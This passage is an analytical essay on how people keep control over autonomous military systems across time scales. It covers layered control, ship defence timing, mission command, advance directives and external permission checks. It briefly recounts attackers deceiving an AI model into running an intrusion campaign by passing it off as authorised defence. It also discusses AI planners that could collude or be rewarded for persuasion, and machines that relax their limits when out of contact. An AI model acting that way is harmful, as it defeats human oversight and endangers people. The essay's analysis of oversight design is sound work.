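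The engineer James Albus and his colleagues at NIST extended the idea to many layers. Their Real-time Control System, or RCS, began as a controller for laboratory robots in the 1970s, and they later adapted it for army ground vehicles. Albus writes in *A Reference Model Architecture for Computational Intelligence* that the layers differ chiefly in the bandwidth of their control loops, meaning how quickly each loop can respond to change. Albus and Barbera, in *RCS*, give typical planning horizons, from a twentieth of a second for a single motor to 24 hours for a battalion. The maps grow with the planning horizons, from 5 metres to 500 kilometres.

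Every layer in RCS has the same components. A planner proposes a plan, a model of the world predicts its result, and another process scores that result. The planner keeps the new plan if it scores higher than the best one so far. Separate components called executors carry out the current plan and react to emergencies without waiting for the planner. A layer's planning horizon is therefore different from its reaction time. For example, a layer that plans two hours ahead may replace its plan after a few minutes.

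RCS also allows an operator to connect at any layer. A person can steer a vehicle that normally steers itself, but must then keep up with a layer that plans half a second ahead. An operator who connects at a higher layer has more time but can control less detail.

The army had a practical reason to want this design. Albus (1997) explains in *4-D/RCS* that the army's vehicles would usually be out of their operators' line of sight, with radio links that carried at most 20 kilobytes a second and often failed. The vehicles therefore had to accept orders for a whole mission and carry them out with or without contact, and one supervisor might direct as many as six. Albus also wrote that no program could yet reason through the complexities of a real battlefield, which was part of the reason people held the top layers of his design. Better software would remove that reason, and anyone who still wanted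 people there would have to rely on the arguments about purpose and responsibility.

Many robot builders of the 1990s settled on three layers. In 3T, which came from NASA's Johnson Space Center and the company Metrica, the bottom layer consists of skills, which are tight loops between sensors and motors for jobs such as following a wall. A sequencer in the middle switches skills on and off in the right order and handles routine failures. A planner at the top chooses the robot's tasks over a longer period, and it can run slowly because the skills keep the robot from hitting anything in the meantime. All three layers are software. Layering divides work by speed, and it gives people control only if the designers place them where two layers meet and give them the power to change something.

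In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau treated a car and its driver as a single system and divided its control into four layers. The table shows these layers beside those of RCS. The times for RCS are planning horizons, while those for the car are how long each activity typically lasts.

| Time scale | Army vehicles in RCS | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Motor signals (0.05 seconds); steering and speed (0.5 seconds) | Tracking: holding speed, distance and lane position. Highly automated |
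| Seconds to a minute | Paths clear of obstacles (5 seconds); one vehicle's task (50 seconds) | Regulating: choosing a target speed or position in traffic. Partly automated |
| Minutes to hours | A section of vehicles (10 minutes); a platoon (2 hours) | Monitoring: watching traffic, hazards, location and fuel. Little automation |
| A day or a whole journey | A battalion's schedule (24 hours) | Targeting: choosing the destination, which takes minutes and mostly happens before departure. Little automation |

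Hollnagel and colleagues held that the driver and car have to be in control at every level at once, whereas earlier models had assumed that a driver controls one level at a time and switches between them. Their reason was that a disturbance at one level can spread to the others. When an automatic safety system cuts in, it disrupts the manoeuvre the driver is making, and a large enough disruption can draw the driver's attention away from the traffic. Disturbances also spread downwards, so a driver who has to arrive earlier may overtake more dangerously, even though the rules of the road are the same. A military headquarters that brings forward a deadline could likewise make all the machines below it take more risks without changing any of their bounds.

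A later version of this model has had some testing on people under pressure. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues used it in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026) to analyse 22 airline crews in a research simulator. Twelve crews had to abandon a landing because of wind and poor visibility. Their autopilot then stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike knocked out one engine and damaged two more, which surged until the crew reduced thrust. They had to keep the aircraft flying while deciding whether to land at once or work out what was wrong first. The other ten crews faced an overheating engine, a lightning strike, an automatic throttle fault that appeared in no manual, and a storm approaching the airport they had just left.

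In both experiments, crews that performed well tended to move between the layers frequently and regularly, and the researchers' assessments agreed with those of industry experts. This correlation comes from a small number of crews, and the better crews may have had more attention to spare. In a cockpit, two people sitting side by side can also manage every connection between the layers, whereas a military force divides those connections among several headquarters. The result supports keeping the layers in regular contact but does not establish that a chain of command can do so as well as a flight crew.

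### The timing condition

A person can control a joint only if the interval between decisions is longer than the time it takes to report, judge and transmit. In symbols, the condition is

*T* > *r* + *j* + *s*

where *T* is the interval between one decision about goals or bounds and the next one that events demand, *r* is the time to prepare and deliver a report, *j* is the time a person needs to judge it, and *s* is the time to send new orders and put them into effect.

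Suppose reporting takes two minutes, judging takes five and sending orders takes one. An officer who handles one case at a time needs eight minutes for each, and can easily keep up if a decision is due every half hour. If one is due every five minutes, the officer finishes only seven of the twelve due in an hour. The backlog then grows by about five an hour, and the officer will be tempted to clear it by approving cases in batches, as Hill and Gerras predicted.

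Designers should compare the shortest interval they expect between decisions with the longest delay, because meeting the condition on average is not enough. An officer who usually needs five minutes to judge a report may need forty when the report is confusing. Confusing reports are most likely in a crisis, when decisions also have to be made more often.

Scheduled reports add a delay that is easy to overlook. If the drones report once an hour, the officer won't see a mistake made just after one report until the next, and it can continue for 68 minutes before new orders stop it. Reporting every ten minutes would shorten that by fifty minutes, provided that the officer could still keep up, while judging reports twice as fast would shorten it by only two and a half.

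Acting on old information can also make things worse. Someone who keeps turning up the hot tap before the warmer water reaches the shower is likely to scald themselves. Similarly, a headquarters working from hour-old reports might send drones to fill a gap that the group has already closed, and open another by moving them. It would do better to get reports faster, or to make smaller changes and wait for each to take effect.

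Time is only one of the things a person at a joint needs. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), who study the safety of systems such as nuclear power plants, name four necessary conditions for control: a model of the system, a way to observe its state, a way to influence it, and a preference among the possible outcomes. A general whose orders are jammed may receive excellent reports a day in advance and still have no way to influence events. A divided cabinet may have working communications and plenty of time but no agreed preference.

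In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory adopt a NATO research group's description of control as the ability to make "informed choices in sufficient time" to produce a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. They accept that jamming, numbers or speed can make live supervision impossible. People then have to exercise control beforehand, which places a heavier burden on those who test the system, set its bounds and decide where to use it.

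### A ship under missile attack

Ship defence shows how much can be settled beforehand. The figures here are illustrative and rest on geometry, not on the performance of any particular ship or missile. A missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is fairly close. Allowing for the way air bends radar waves, the greatest distance in kilometres at which a radar can see it is roughly

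4.12 × (√*a* + √*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar at 20 metres sees a missile at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 92 seconds to cover that distance. One at 850 metres per second takes about 33.

Suppose eight missiles appear together and an officer approves the response to each in turn, taking ten seconds each time. The eighth approval comes after 80 seconds, when the slower missiles are 12 seconds, or about 3.6 kilometres, from the ship. If the ship's defences need 20 seconds to launch and hit, the officer has only 72 seconds for approvals, so the eighth comes too late. With the faster missiles, the officer has 13 seconds, enough for one approval.

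The officer could instead approve a response to the whole raid. One ten-second judgment would then cover all eight missiles, with only three seconds to spare at the higher speed. But nobody would check each contact separately, so if one of the eight is actually a friendly helicopter flying low, the approval would cover it too. To keep the helicopter safe, the crew has to make some decisions before the raid begins.

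| When | Decisions | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Hours before | Whether to allow automatic fire at all; which directions to close because airliners or friendly aircraft use them; what height and speed mark a contact as a missile; how many engagements to allow before the system stops | The captain and staff |
| Minutes before | Whether a warning justifies switching to automatic; where the helicopter should go; which directions to open or close | The officer on watch |
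| Seconds before | Which missile to engage first, when to fire and whether to fire again | The machine, while the officer keeps a hand on the control that stops it |
| Minutes after | Whether the targets were what they seemed; whether to go back to manual | The officer on watch, then the captain |

The captain has hours to decide whether a busy airway makes automatic fire too dangerous, and can ask for advice. The officer on watch has a few minutes to move the helicopter, which is easy then but impossible once the missiles are in view. Nobody has to pick out a helicopter among eight contacts in ten seconds. But automatic fire in the last few seconds is only as safe as the earlier decisions, and the officer needs some warning that a raid is likely. Without it, the crew must either leave the system on automatic for long periods or risk being caught in manual.

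Detecting missiles from further away can give people enough time to make a decision that had become too fast for them. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the missiles about 235 kilometres away, if it was powerful enough to pick them out against the waves. The slower missiles would then be 13 minutes from the ship and the faster ones more than four and a half. Even allowing for the time the aircraft's report takes to reach the ship, the officer could judge all eight separately. Whether an engagement is too fast for people therefore depends on the sensors and communication links as well as on the missile.

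### The cost of a late correction

People at a slower layer correct mistakes after some of them have happened, and a commander can estimate how many will occur during the delay. For example, if a system carries out six engagements a minute and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, it makes an average of 0.12 errors a minute until someone stops it.

| When the engagements stop | Engagements | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
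|---|---|---|---|
| A person stops them after 5 minutes | 30 | 0.6 | 45% |
| A person stops them after 60 minutes | 360 | 7.2 | Over 99% |
| The system reaches a cap of 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 33% |

The cap of twenty engagements takes effect after three minutes and twenty seconds. It works even if nobody has noticed a mistake and an enemy has cut the link, so it can protect against errors when headquarters is slow to respond or can't be reached. However, a ship whose system stops after twenty engagements is defenceless against the twenty-first missile. A commander could authorise another twenty, but at this rate would have to do so every three minutes and twenty seconds, and the timing condition applies to that decision too. A low cap is therefore better suited to an attack that can wait than to the defence of a ship.

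The table assumes that errors are independent, so that one wrong engagement does not affect the chance of another. Software errors are often not independent. Suppose that the system works perfectly on 98 days out of 100, and that on the other two a fault makes it misidentify every target. The average error rate is still 2 per cent and the expected numbers of errors are the same as before, but all the errors fall on those two days. On each of them, the system makes 30 errors if the fault is corrected after five minutes, and 360 if it is corrected after an hour.

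The cap now limits the damage on a bad day to 20 wrong engagements, which matters more than the small reduction in the average. But if ten ships run the same software, the fault can affect all of them at once, and ten separate caps allow 200 wrong engagements, so a fleet also needs a cap on the total.

Tests can miss a fault of this kind. If bad days occur at random, a fifty-day trial has about a 36 per cent chance of including none, and the testers might then reasonably report a perfect record. People at a joint are more useful against a shared fault than against independent errors, because the first confirmed mistake is a strong reason to halt every machine that might have the same fault. Finding an independent error reveals little about the next engagement, and a person can reduce the total number of such errors only by stopping the system or improving it.

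### How layered control fails

Sorting decisions by speed alone goes wrong when a fast event has consequences serious enough that a slower layer should handle the decision, as when a gun takes two seconds to shoot down a nuclear-armed state's aircraft. Pilling reports that lawyers, campaigners and the Red Cross fear autonomous weapons could cause sudden and unexpected escalations of this kind. The remedy is to sort decisions by consequence as well as speed, and to decide in advance to keep the most serious ones out of the fast layer. In addition to setting the usual bounds, Boardman and McNeish suggest programming the system's responses to particular situations.

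For example, a navy might let a ship near a disputed border fire automatically on missiles but not on aircraft. If an aircraft came too close, the system would turn the ship, jam the aircraft's radar and alert the captain immediately. An aircraft that did intend to attack might then hit the ship first. No arrangement of layers removes this choice between the risk of being hit and the risk of starting a war, but the navy's political leaders can make it in advance, with time to deliberate, so that the crew does not have to make it in two seconds.

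Misleading summaries cause a different failure, because people at the upper layers mostly see what the lower ones send them. In *Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, Lintern and Kugler describe how accident analysts who use layered models usually trace a disaster either to loose control on the way down or to imprecise, unreliable or incomplete feedback on the way up. A report that a force has destroyed 94 per cent of its targets may be accurate by the software's definition but misleading if the software counts anything that has stopped moving as destroyed.

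A system can also mask a problem by compensating for it. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen, Williams and Cherry (2021) give the example of an uncrewed boat with seaweed round its propeller. The software increases engine power to hold the planned speed. If it reports only speed and position, the boat appears to be working normally until it reaches the engine's limit and fails without warning. They call such automation brittle, and fear that one sudden failure could set off others.

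They propose graceful degradation, in which the system would show its operators that it was compensating for a problem and how fast the problem was growing, and would reduce its automation before it reached its limit. They also prefer management by consent, which keeps a person in the loop, to management by exception, which leaves the person on the loop, except when there is almost no time to respond. This second proposal therefore suits the slower joints. All three work for a contractor, Monterey Technologies, and their essay proposes experiments but reports no results. An operator who receives more information needs more time to judge it, which lengthens *j* in the timing condition. Headquarters can limit that burden by examining a small sample of the raw data and checking important claims against a sensor that the reporting system does not control.

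Bounds may also omit a case. The cybernetician Ross Ashby gave the general reason in his law of requisite variety, which states that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance to deal with. People who write bounds hours before an attack have to anticipate those disturbances. Suppose the captain bars the gun from firing into the northern approach until two o'clock so that the helicopter can return. If the helicopter is twenty minutes late and nobody updates the order, it arrives through a sector where the gun is free to fire.

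Boardman and McNeish say that people who rely on prior control must work through the moral, ethical and legal contingencies beforehand. Since they will miss some, a permission to fire should expire unless someone renews it, and a system that meets conditions outside its bounds should stop or ask for instructions. The captain's order wrongly let the protection expire while the permission stayed in force. The same principle can apply when a link fails. Pilling calls a system's ability to keep performing some useful functions between its operator's commands "temporary autonomy". A cautious commander could let a drone that has lost contact keep watching but not attack.

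A rule to stop in unfamiliar conditions works only if the machine can detect that they are unfamiliar. If a hospital ship looked like a warship to the sensors, the software would register no uncertainty and so would not trigger a question. Expiry times and caps still help in that case, because they take effect whether or not the machine detects anything unusual.

Several systems can each stay within well-chosen bounds and still do harm together. Lundberg and Johansson criticise older models for assuming one operator and one automated system. Operators now often work with several systems that their organisations have added one at a time, and some of these exchange little or no data. Suppose two ships have well-chosen bounds and no malfunctions. One fires a decoy rocket to draw off a missile, and the other's automatic gun classifies the rocket as an attack. The gun's shells pass close to the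 first ship, whose own defences respond.

Boardman and McNeish recommend reassessing systems whenever someone connects them, then watching for behaviour that none of them showed alone. Before sailing together, two ships can test their defences jointly and exchange lists of their decoys. Pilling recommends recording all systems' decisions, as a flight recorder does, and giving the systems a common time base so that investigators can establish which event caused which. These records help to prevent later accidents, but to stop one in progress, a commander above both ships needs to see the whole exchange and have a single order that stops both guns.

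These remedies do not extend to an enemy's machines. A navy cannot test its defences together with its opponent's, and no commander has authority over both. If two opposing automatic systems started responding to each other, the exchange would continue until one reached a cap or ran out of ammunition, or until people on at least one side noticed and decided to stop.

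## Military designs in which humans steer between layers

### Mission command among people

Armed forces divided control by time frame long before they had computers. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves them to decide how. The practice goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and NATO has made it its overarching philosophy of command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to machines and lists four functions of the commander: establishing the intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress.

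The intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. Suppose a colonel orders a captain to hold a ridge until dark so that a convoy can cross the river behind it. If the convoy is across by noon, the captain knows the ridge no longer matters and can ask to leave. If the enemy goes round the ridge, the captain can move to block them. A captain told only to hold the ridge until dark would have no basis for either decision. Australian doctrine calls acting on the intent in this way disciplined initiative and treats it as a duty.

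Before an operation starts, commanders check that their subordinates understand it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two procedures for this. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out, including routes, timings and risks, and the commander can correct them. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, scattered units relied on radio without meeting face to face, and in the confusion an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines.

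The British attack on Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982 shows why mission command gives subordinates freedom and why it still needs good communications. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) cites a history of the battle in which a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster because it left subordinates too little freedom. Madison and colleagues emphasise that the British struggled to judge their progress because communications were poor. These accounts are compatible, since subordinates need freedom when a plan fails and their superiors need reports to learn that it has failed.

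### Giving intent to a machine

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. Like Massie, they hold that control conflicts with autonomy, even among people. They see command as compatible with autonomy because a commander gives intent and limits to someone who then acts alone. A machine under command would not need a continuous link, which an enemy could jam, or have to slow down to its operator's pace.

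The conflict depends on Hepworth and colleagues' narrow definition of meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Wood holds that people can control an unsupervised weapon by restricting it before release, which is much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, as it was with Massie. The more substantial new idea is that a machine would interpret its commander's purpose and might let that purpose override a particular limit.

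In a fictional example, a wounded soldier needs surgery but enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle. Its software proposes three routes, with estimates of time, exposure and mechanical risk. The commander chooses a partly covered track and instructs the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, but its message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves it.

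Few people would object to this detour, but the commander approved it after it had begun. Because the vehicle could relax the 5 per cent limit when it was out of contact, the limit restrained it only while the link worked. The commander depends on such a limit most when the link is down.

The main objection to treating a machine as a subordinate is that it does not share a subordinate's understanding. In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker judged that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and gave mixed answers for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues revise his assessment, keeping his verdict on trust but changing all the mixed answers to yes. They cite recent advances in AI and lessons from the evacuation story, but a story in which a vehicle interprets its orders well cannot show that a real vehicle would.

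They reply that a commander needs only good reason to expect that the machine will behave predictably within its bounds, which training, evaluation and certification can provide. In their view, the machine does not have to trust anyone or understand a mission as a person does. That is a reasonable standard, but the back brief, the usual check on understanding, would not show whether a machine meets it. A captain who can explain a plan can often adapt it too, but software may restate an order fluently and still misapply it an hour later. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has settled what it would mean for the machine.

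*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) takes the objection further, arguing that command depends on abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. For example, soldiers who see enemy troops standing unarmed in the open might infer that a ceasefire has begun, even if no message has reached them. The article argues that machine learning instead generalises from past cases, and that more data or computing power would not close the gap. It is about the narrow systems of its time. Later language models readily propose explanations for odd evidence, but experiments are needed to test whether they do so reliably enough in war to be trusted with a commander's intent.

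A machine also cannot be held liable as a human subordinate can. Captains know that if they exceed orders, they may have to justify the decision, lose command or stand trial. Hepworth and colleagues respond that people make a chain of decisions before any autonomous system is deployed, and that the military unit as a whole can be held accountable through its existing rules and doctrine. Devitt instead wants to tie each action to specific people. Her position is safer, because when responsibility is spread across a unit, every member may be able to claim they played only a limited role.

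### Signing the limits in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, models her advance control directive on the advance care directive used in medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding if they later become unable to decide for themselves. An advance control directive would record, before an operation, what an autonomous system may do when people cannot usefully intervene.

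A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speeding up an undersea patrol in which almost nothing happens for weeks. The directive would then set out:

- the system's capabilities and weaknesses, and the terrain and weather it can handle
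- the types of mission it may perform, and the legal rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who answers for which functions, including those the manufacturer designed
- safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the system must keep.

The commander signs the directive, and more senior commanders must understand it well enough to accept ultimate responsibility. Once out of contact, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions authorised for the scenario that matches. When communications return, it hands over its records, which people use to revise the directive for the next operation. Someone serving alongside the machine might be able to intervene during a mission, but otherwise the directive provides little means of changing a decision until the machine is back in contact.

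*The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the retired US general David Petraeus and Flanagan, describes similar preparation for whole formations of machines. Their goal is "autonomy from launch", in which drones, ground vehicles and vessels would coordinate with one another and choose among authorised actions from the start of a mission, with or without contact with human operators. Before launch, the commander would specify the area, time limits, permitted targets, prohibited actions, conditions for aborting, and what the machines should do in situations nobody anticipated. For example, the machines might attack armoured vehicles in a defined corridor but need human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People would monitor the formation and could retask it or abort the mission while the link lasted.

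These limits are more flexible than a weapons control status, which applies one rule to every unidentified aircraft, but they still depend on the information the machine has. If medics set up a field hospital after launch and the link is down, the software will not apply the 500-metre rule there.

Devitt takes seriously the objection that no directive can foresee everything, because the medical evidence supports it. She cites research that found little connection between advance care directives and the outcomes that matter to patients. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She replies that machines are easier to limit than people, that planners might find a subset of functions for which directives work, and that a machine will not change its mind about what it agreed to. This answers a worry about disobedience, but medical directives often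 fail because the patient's condition turns out differently from what anyone imagined. A perfectly obedient machine would have the same problem in war. Planners can foresee more in her less controversial examples, such as a robot that searches for trapped miners or a torpedo sent to disable a ship.

The medical comparison is also weak because a patient consents to what will happen to their own body, while civilians in a patrol area have signed nothing. A directive can establish who is responsible for harming those civilians without their having consented to the risk. Devitt considers the objection that a commander, unlike a patient, signs without personal risk, and replies that commanders risk legal blame and lasting moral distress. This reply does not address the civilians' lack of consent.

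A commander may also sign without understanding what the limits allow. Devitt argues that someone who receives only partial information, chosen to suit another person's agenda, is not acting freely enough to bear moral responsibility. She also warns against turning the decision into a box-ticking exercise. She proposes training and assessing commanders in probabilistic reasoning, how the particular system works and how to give it instructions, with many hours of simulation before they sign. The best candidates might be patient people who enjoy detail, rather than officers who thrive on quick decisions in battle.

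That preparation may not keep up with the equipment. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise doctrine. If an update changes how a drone recognises vehicles, the drone may no longer behave as it did in the commander's simulations. Devitt expects armed forces to build a library of directives, so that later ones take less work than the first. But Lindsay lists unmanageable administrative complexity among the unintended consequences of automating military institutions.

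### Writing intent into the software

Annett and Giordano, whose work on how software narrows a commander's options was discussed earlier, propose building the commander's preferences into that software. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026), they argue that a person asked to approve a strike is involved too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at each of those earlier steps would sacrifice the speed that makes the software attractive. They conclude that, before the operation begins, people should set the constraints and priorities that shape every step.

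They describe this with a mathematical analogy. A(*f*) represents the machine's behaviour, sorted by how often its parts change. The slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast parts are reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part to suit the mission and the acceptable risk, much as a stereo equaliser adjusts bass and treble. The result, S(*f*), is what the machine actually does. Supervision would have more influence in a calm situation, and the machine's own responses would have more in a fast-changing one.

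The analogy captures the difference between slow and fast layers, but Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure these quantities for a real drone. They also define S(*f*) inconsistently, as the resulting behaviour in their text and as the supervisory constraints in the caption to their graph. Speed of change also does not indicate how serious a decision is, since a decision to fire on a nuclear power's aircraft can be both fast and serious.

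Weights also differ from prohibitions because a high enough military value can outweigh a penalty. Suppose the software scores each plan by its military value minus a penalty for danger to civilians. One plan has a value of 40 and a penalty of 30, for a score of 10. A safer plan has a value of 8 and no penalty, so the software picks the dangerous one. If staff raise all penalties by half, the dangerous plan scores minus 5 and the safer plan wins. But a third plan, just as dangerous and with a military value of 100, would still score 55 and beat both. A prohibition would exclude it whatever its value. Annett and Giordano want both constraints and weights, but they don't say which parts of a commander's intent should be constraints and which should be weights.

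Their view of human approval has changed quickly. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) used the same name, synthesized command, for a model in which people immediately evaluated and approved target designation and engagement. They accepted that this would cause delay but argued that it allowed better discernment, because only human reasoning could weigh proportionality. The second part of *Losing the Loop*, in April 2026, still required human checkpoints during escalation. A month later they called the standard answer, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". If only people can weigh proportionality, this newer position would require people to weigh it in advance for a class of attacks, which Roff and Moyes reject.

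The April essay is more specific about human roles. Annett and Giordano set out five levels of autonomy and the engagement each one requires.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Engagement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decide directly | Interpret and check the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | Decide, with structured reliance on the system | Question its assumptions and logic |
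| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Oversee and intervene | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within defined missions | Exercise authority through design and authorisation | Build in ethical constraints and accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Oversee strategy, away from the moment of action | Test before deployment, and set institutional and doctrinal limits |

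Commanders could move a system between levels to suit the mission. High-risk operations would require deeper human involvement, while urgent ones could use more autonomy with safeguards. A missile attack near a busy air route is both risky and urgent, and Annett and Giordano do not say which should take priority. Deciding to change the level also takes time, so a commander can do it only where the timing condition allows.

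### Enforcing permission at the moment of action

All these proposals rely on the machine to stay within its limits. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants a separate mechanism to enforce those limits. He cites a cyberattack, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025, in which attackers deceived a model into treating their operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion campaign against about thirty organisations. A safeguard inside the model can fail in the same way as the model, because an enemy may be able to persuade the model to ignore its limits.

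In Oktenli's design, the model proposes an action and a mechanism outside the model checks whether it is authorised. The designers could anchor this mechanism in hardware the model cannot alter. People decide beforehand which actions the machine may take alone. It might be free to move or collect more sensor data, but need a person's approval for a strike that risks irreversible harm. Before such a strike, it would pause for a limited time and abort if no authorisation arrived. The possible outcomes are to act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. If the link works, the commander can change a decision by granting or withholding permission for the next serious action.

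This fixes the weakness in the evacuation story, because silence from headquarters would never count as consent. But it also gives an enemy a reason to jam the link, since jamming would stop the attacks. Holding fire can also be dangerous. A ship that held fire because it lacked authorisation could sink, so its captain would have to authorise automatic defence before a raid.

Oktenli also warns that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and that checking each step separately would miss it. He says that his design solves this problem, but it ties permission to the importance of a target, which still means checking one action at a time. Ten drones could each move a kilometre closer to a border without needing approval, and together alarm the country on the other side. The mechanism would also need to track the whole sequence, perhaps with a limit on total movement towards the border.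 His approach is still useful for equipment whose workings the buyer cannot inspect, because the mechanism controls only the model's authority to act and does not rely on knowing how the model works.

### Separating plans from choices

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* divides the work of large AI-assisted projects by role, though he did not write it specifically for military command. Several AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans, with AI advisers pointing out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with set authority and resources, and others assess the results so that people can revise both the plan and its aims. Drexler compares this to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which nobody understood everything and no single agent controlled the whole.

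An air force could plan a week of patrols this way. Three programs might each propose a schedule, a fourth might look for flaws, and an officer would then choose one schedule. The drones would fly it within limits on fuel and area. A separate team would compare their reports with other evidence. This would help catch the mistake Annett and Giordano warned of, in which a force judges its strikes with the same data it used to choose the targets. Drexler expects competing planners, critics and monitors to make collusion among AI systems difficult, but systems can share an error without colluding. If a planner and its critic both use a map that wrongly labels a warehouse as an ammunition depot, both will rate the warehouse as a good target.

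Scoring planners on the successes they bring about can also reward them for persuasion. Suppose a plan has a 60 per cent chance of success if the officer adopts it. Making the plan more persuasive could raise the chance of adoption from 50 to 90 per cent, which would raise the planner's expected score from 0.30 to 0.54 without improving the plan. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler proposes scoring plans only on what would happen if someone adopted them. The expected score would then be 0.60 however persuasive the plan was. He adds that competition between developers may still favour advice that appeals to users over advice that helps them.

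The same report distinguishes participating in a process, which can delay it, from guiding and monitoring it from outside, which need not cause delay. Drexler developed this distinction for AI research, where steps inside the loop need not directly affect the world, and he cautions that applications raise different problems. In war, a mistake inside the loop may kill someone before the monitor sees it. In a post on what he calls the open agency model, Drexler also writes that his separation of roles best suits tasks that people coordinate over time, such as building a factory. It therefore fits campaign planning and logistics better than missile defence.

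### One patrol under two designs

The designs differ most when a machine is out of contact and its orders have become outdated. Suppose an army sends four armed drones to patrol a road so that enemy armoured vehicles cannot reach a bridge. The drones may attack only armoured vehicles, only along a ten-kilometre stretch of the road and never within 500 metres of a hospital. They must return by 18:00. The table shows how this invented patrol would work under meaningful human command, in which the drones interpret the commander's intent, and under Oktenli's design, in which each attack needs a person's permission.

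| Time | Event | Drones that interpret intent | Drones that need permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The commander issues orders | They restate the mission and propose a search pattern, which the commander approves | The commander approves the pattern and lets them move and search freely |
| 09:00 | Fog covers part of the road | They change the pattern and report it | They change the pattern and report it |
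| 11:30 | Jamming cuts the link | They continue the mission | They keep searching but cannot obtain permission to attack |
| 12:10 | Two armoured vehicles enter the patrol area | They attack | They wait one minute, then abort; the vehicles reach the bridge |
| 12:15 | The government agrees to a ceasefire from 13:00 | Headquarters cannot tell them | Headquarters cannot tell them |
| 13:20 | An armoured column approaches the bridge on a side road, 300 metres outside the patrol area | They may cross the boundary and attack, which breaks the ceasefire | They wait one minute, then abort |
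| 15:00 | The link returns | Headquarters learns of the attack and orders them only to watch | Headquarters orders them only to watch |

Drones that need permission keep the ceasefire but let two vehicles through while the war is still on, whereas drones that interpret intent stop those vehicles but may also attack after the government has promised to stop. Hepworth and colleagues' own example involved a detour, and a commander using their approach could make the boundary of an armed patrol absolute. That would protect the column on the side road but not on the main road, where an attack would satisfy the commander's intent and every limit, even though those orders were out of date.

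A human patrol leader might also attack, but would have a chance of noticing that something had changed, for example if the crews had their hatches open and their guns pointing backwards. To cover that case in the drones' orders, a commander would have to think of it in advance.

A permission that expires would combine some advantages of both designs. Suppose the drones that interpret intent may attack for one hour after their last contact with headquarters. They lost contact at 11:30, so they could attack at 12:10 but not at 13:20. The government would also know that it could safely promise a ceasefire for any time after 12:30, because every drone would by then have received new orders or lost its permission to attack. A shorter permission would let the government stop the fighting sooner, but it would also let an enemy stop the drones from attacking by jamming the link for less time. Political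 leaders should help choose the length of the permission because it determines how quickly they can keep a promise to stop fighting.

### Designs on paper and designs in use

Mission command has a long record among people, though Western armed forces differ considerably in how they apply it. There is much less evidence for the proposals for machines. Hepworth and colleagues report no trial, and the vehicle in their story does not exist. Devitt says she only proposes a method. She points to an existing wargame tool that can corrupt sensor readings and delay messages, but the tool needs further development before anyone can verify it. Annett and Giordano report no trial of synthesized command, and Oktenli reports none of his permission mechanism. Drexler relies on the record of human institutions and on trends in how developers combine AI systems.

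Of these designs, autonomy from launch is the closest to use. Petraeus and Flanagan say it exists "only in fledgling form": thousands of individual drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, while people steer millions of others remotely. The formations they describe are still a prospect, and the United States has no joint doctrine for commanding them.

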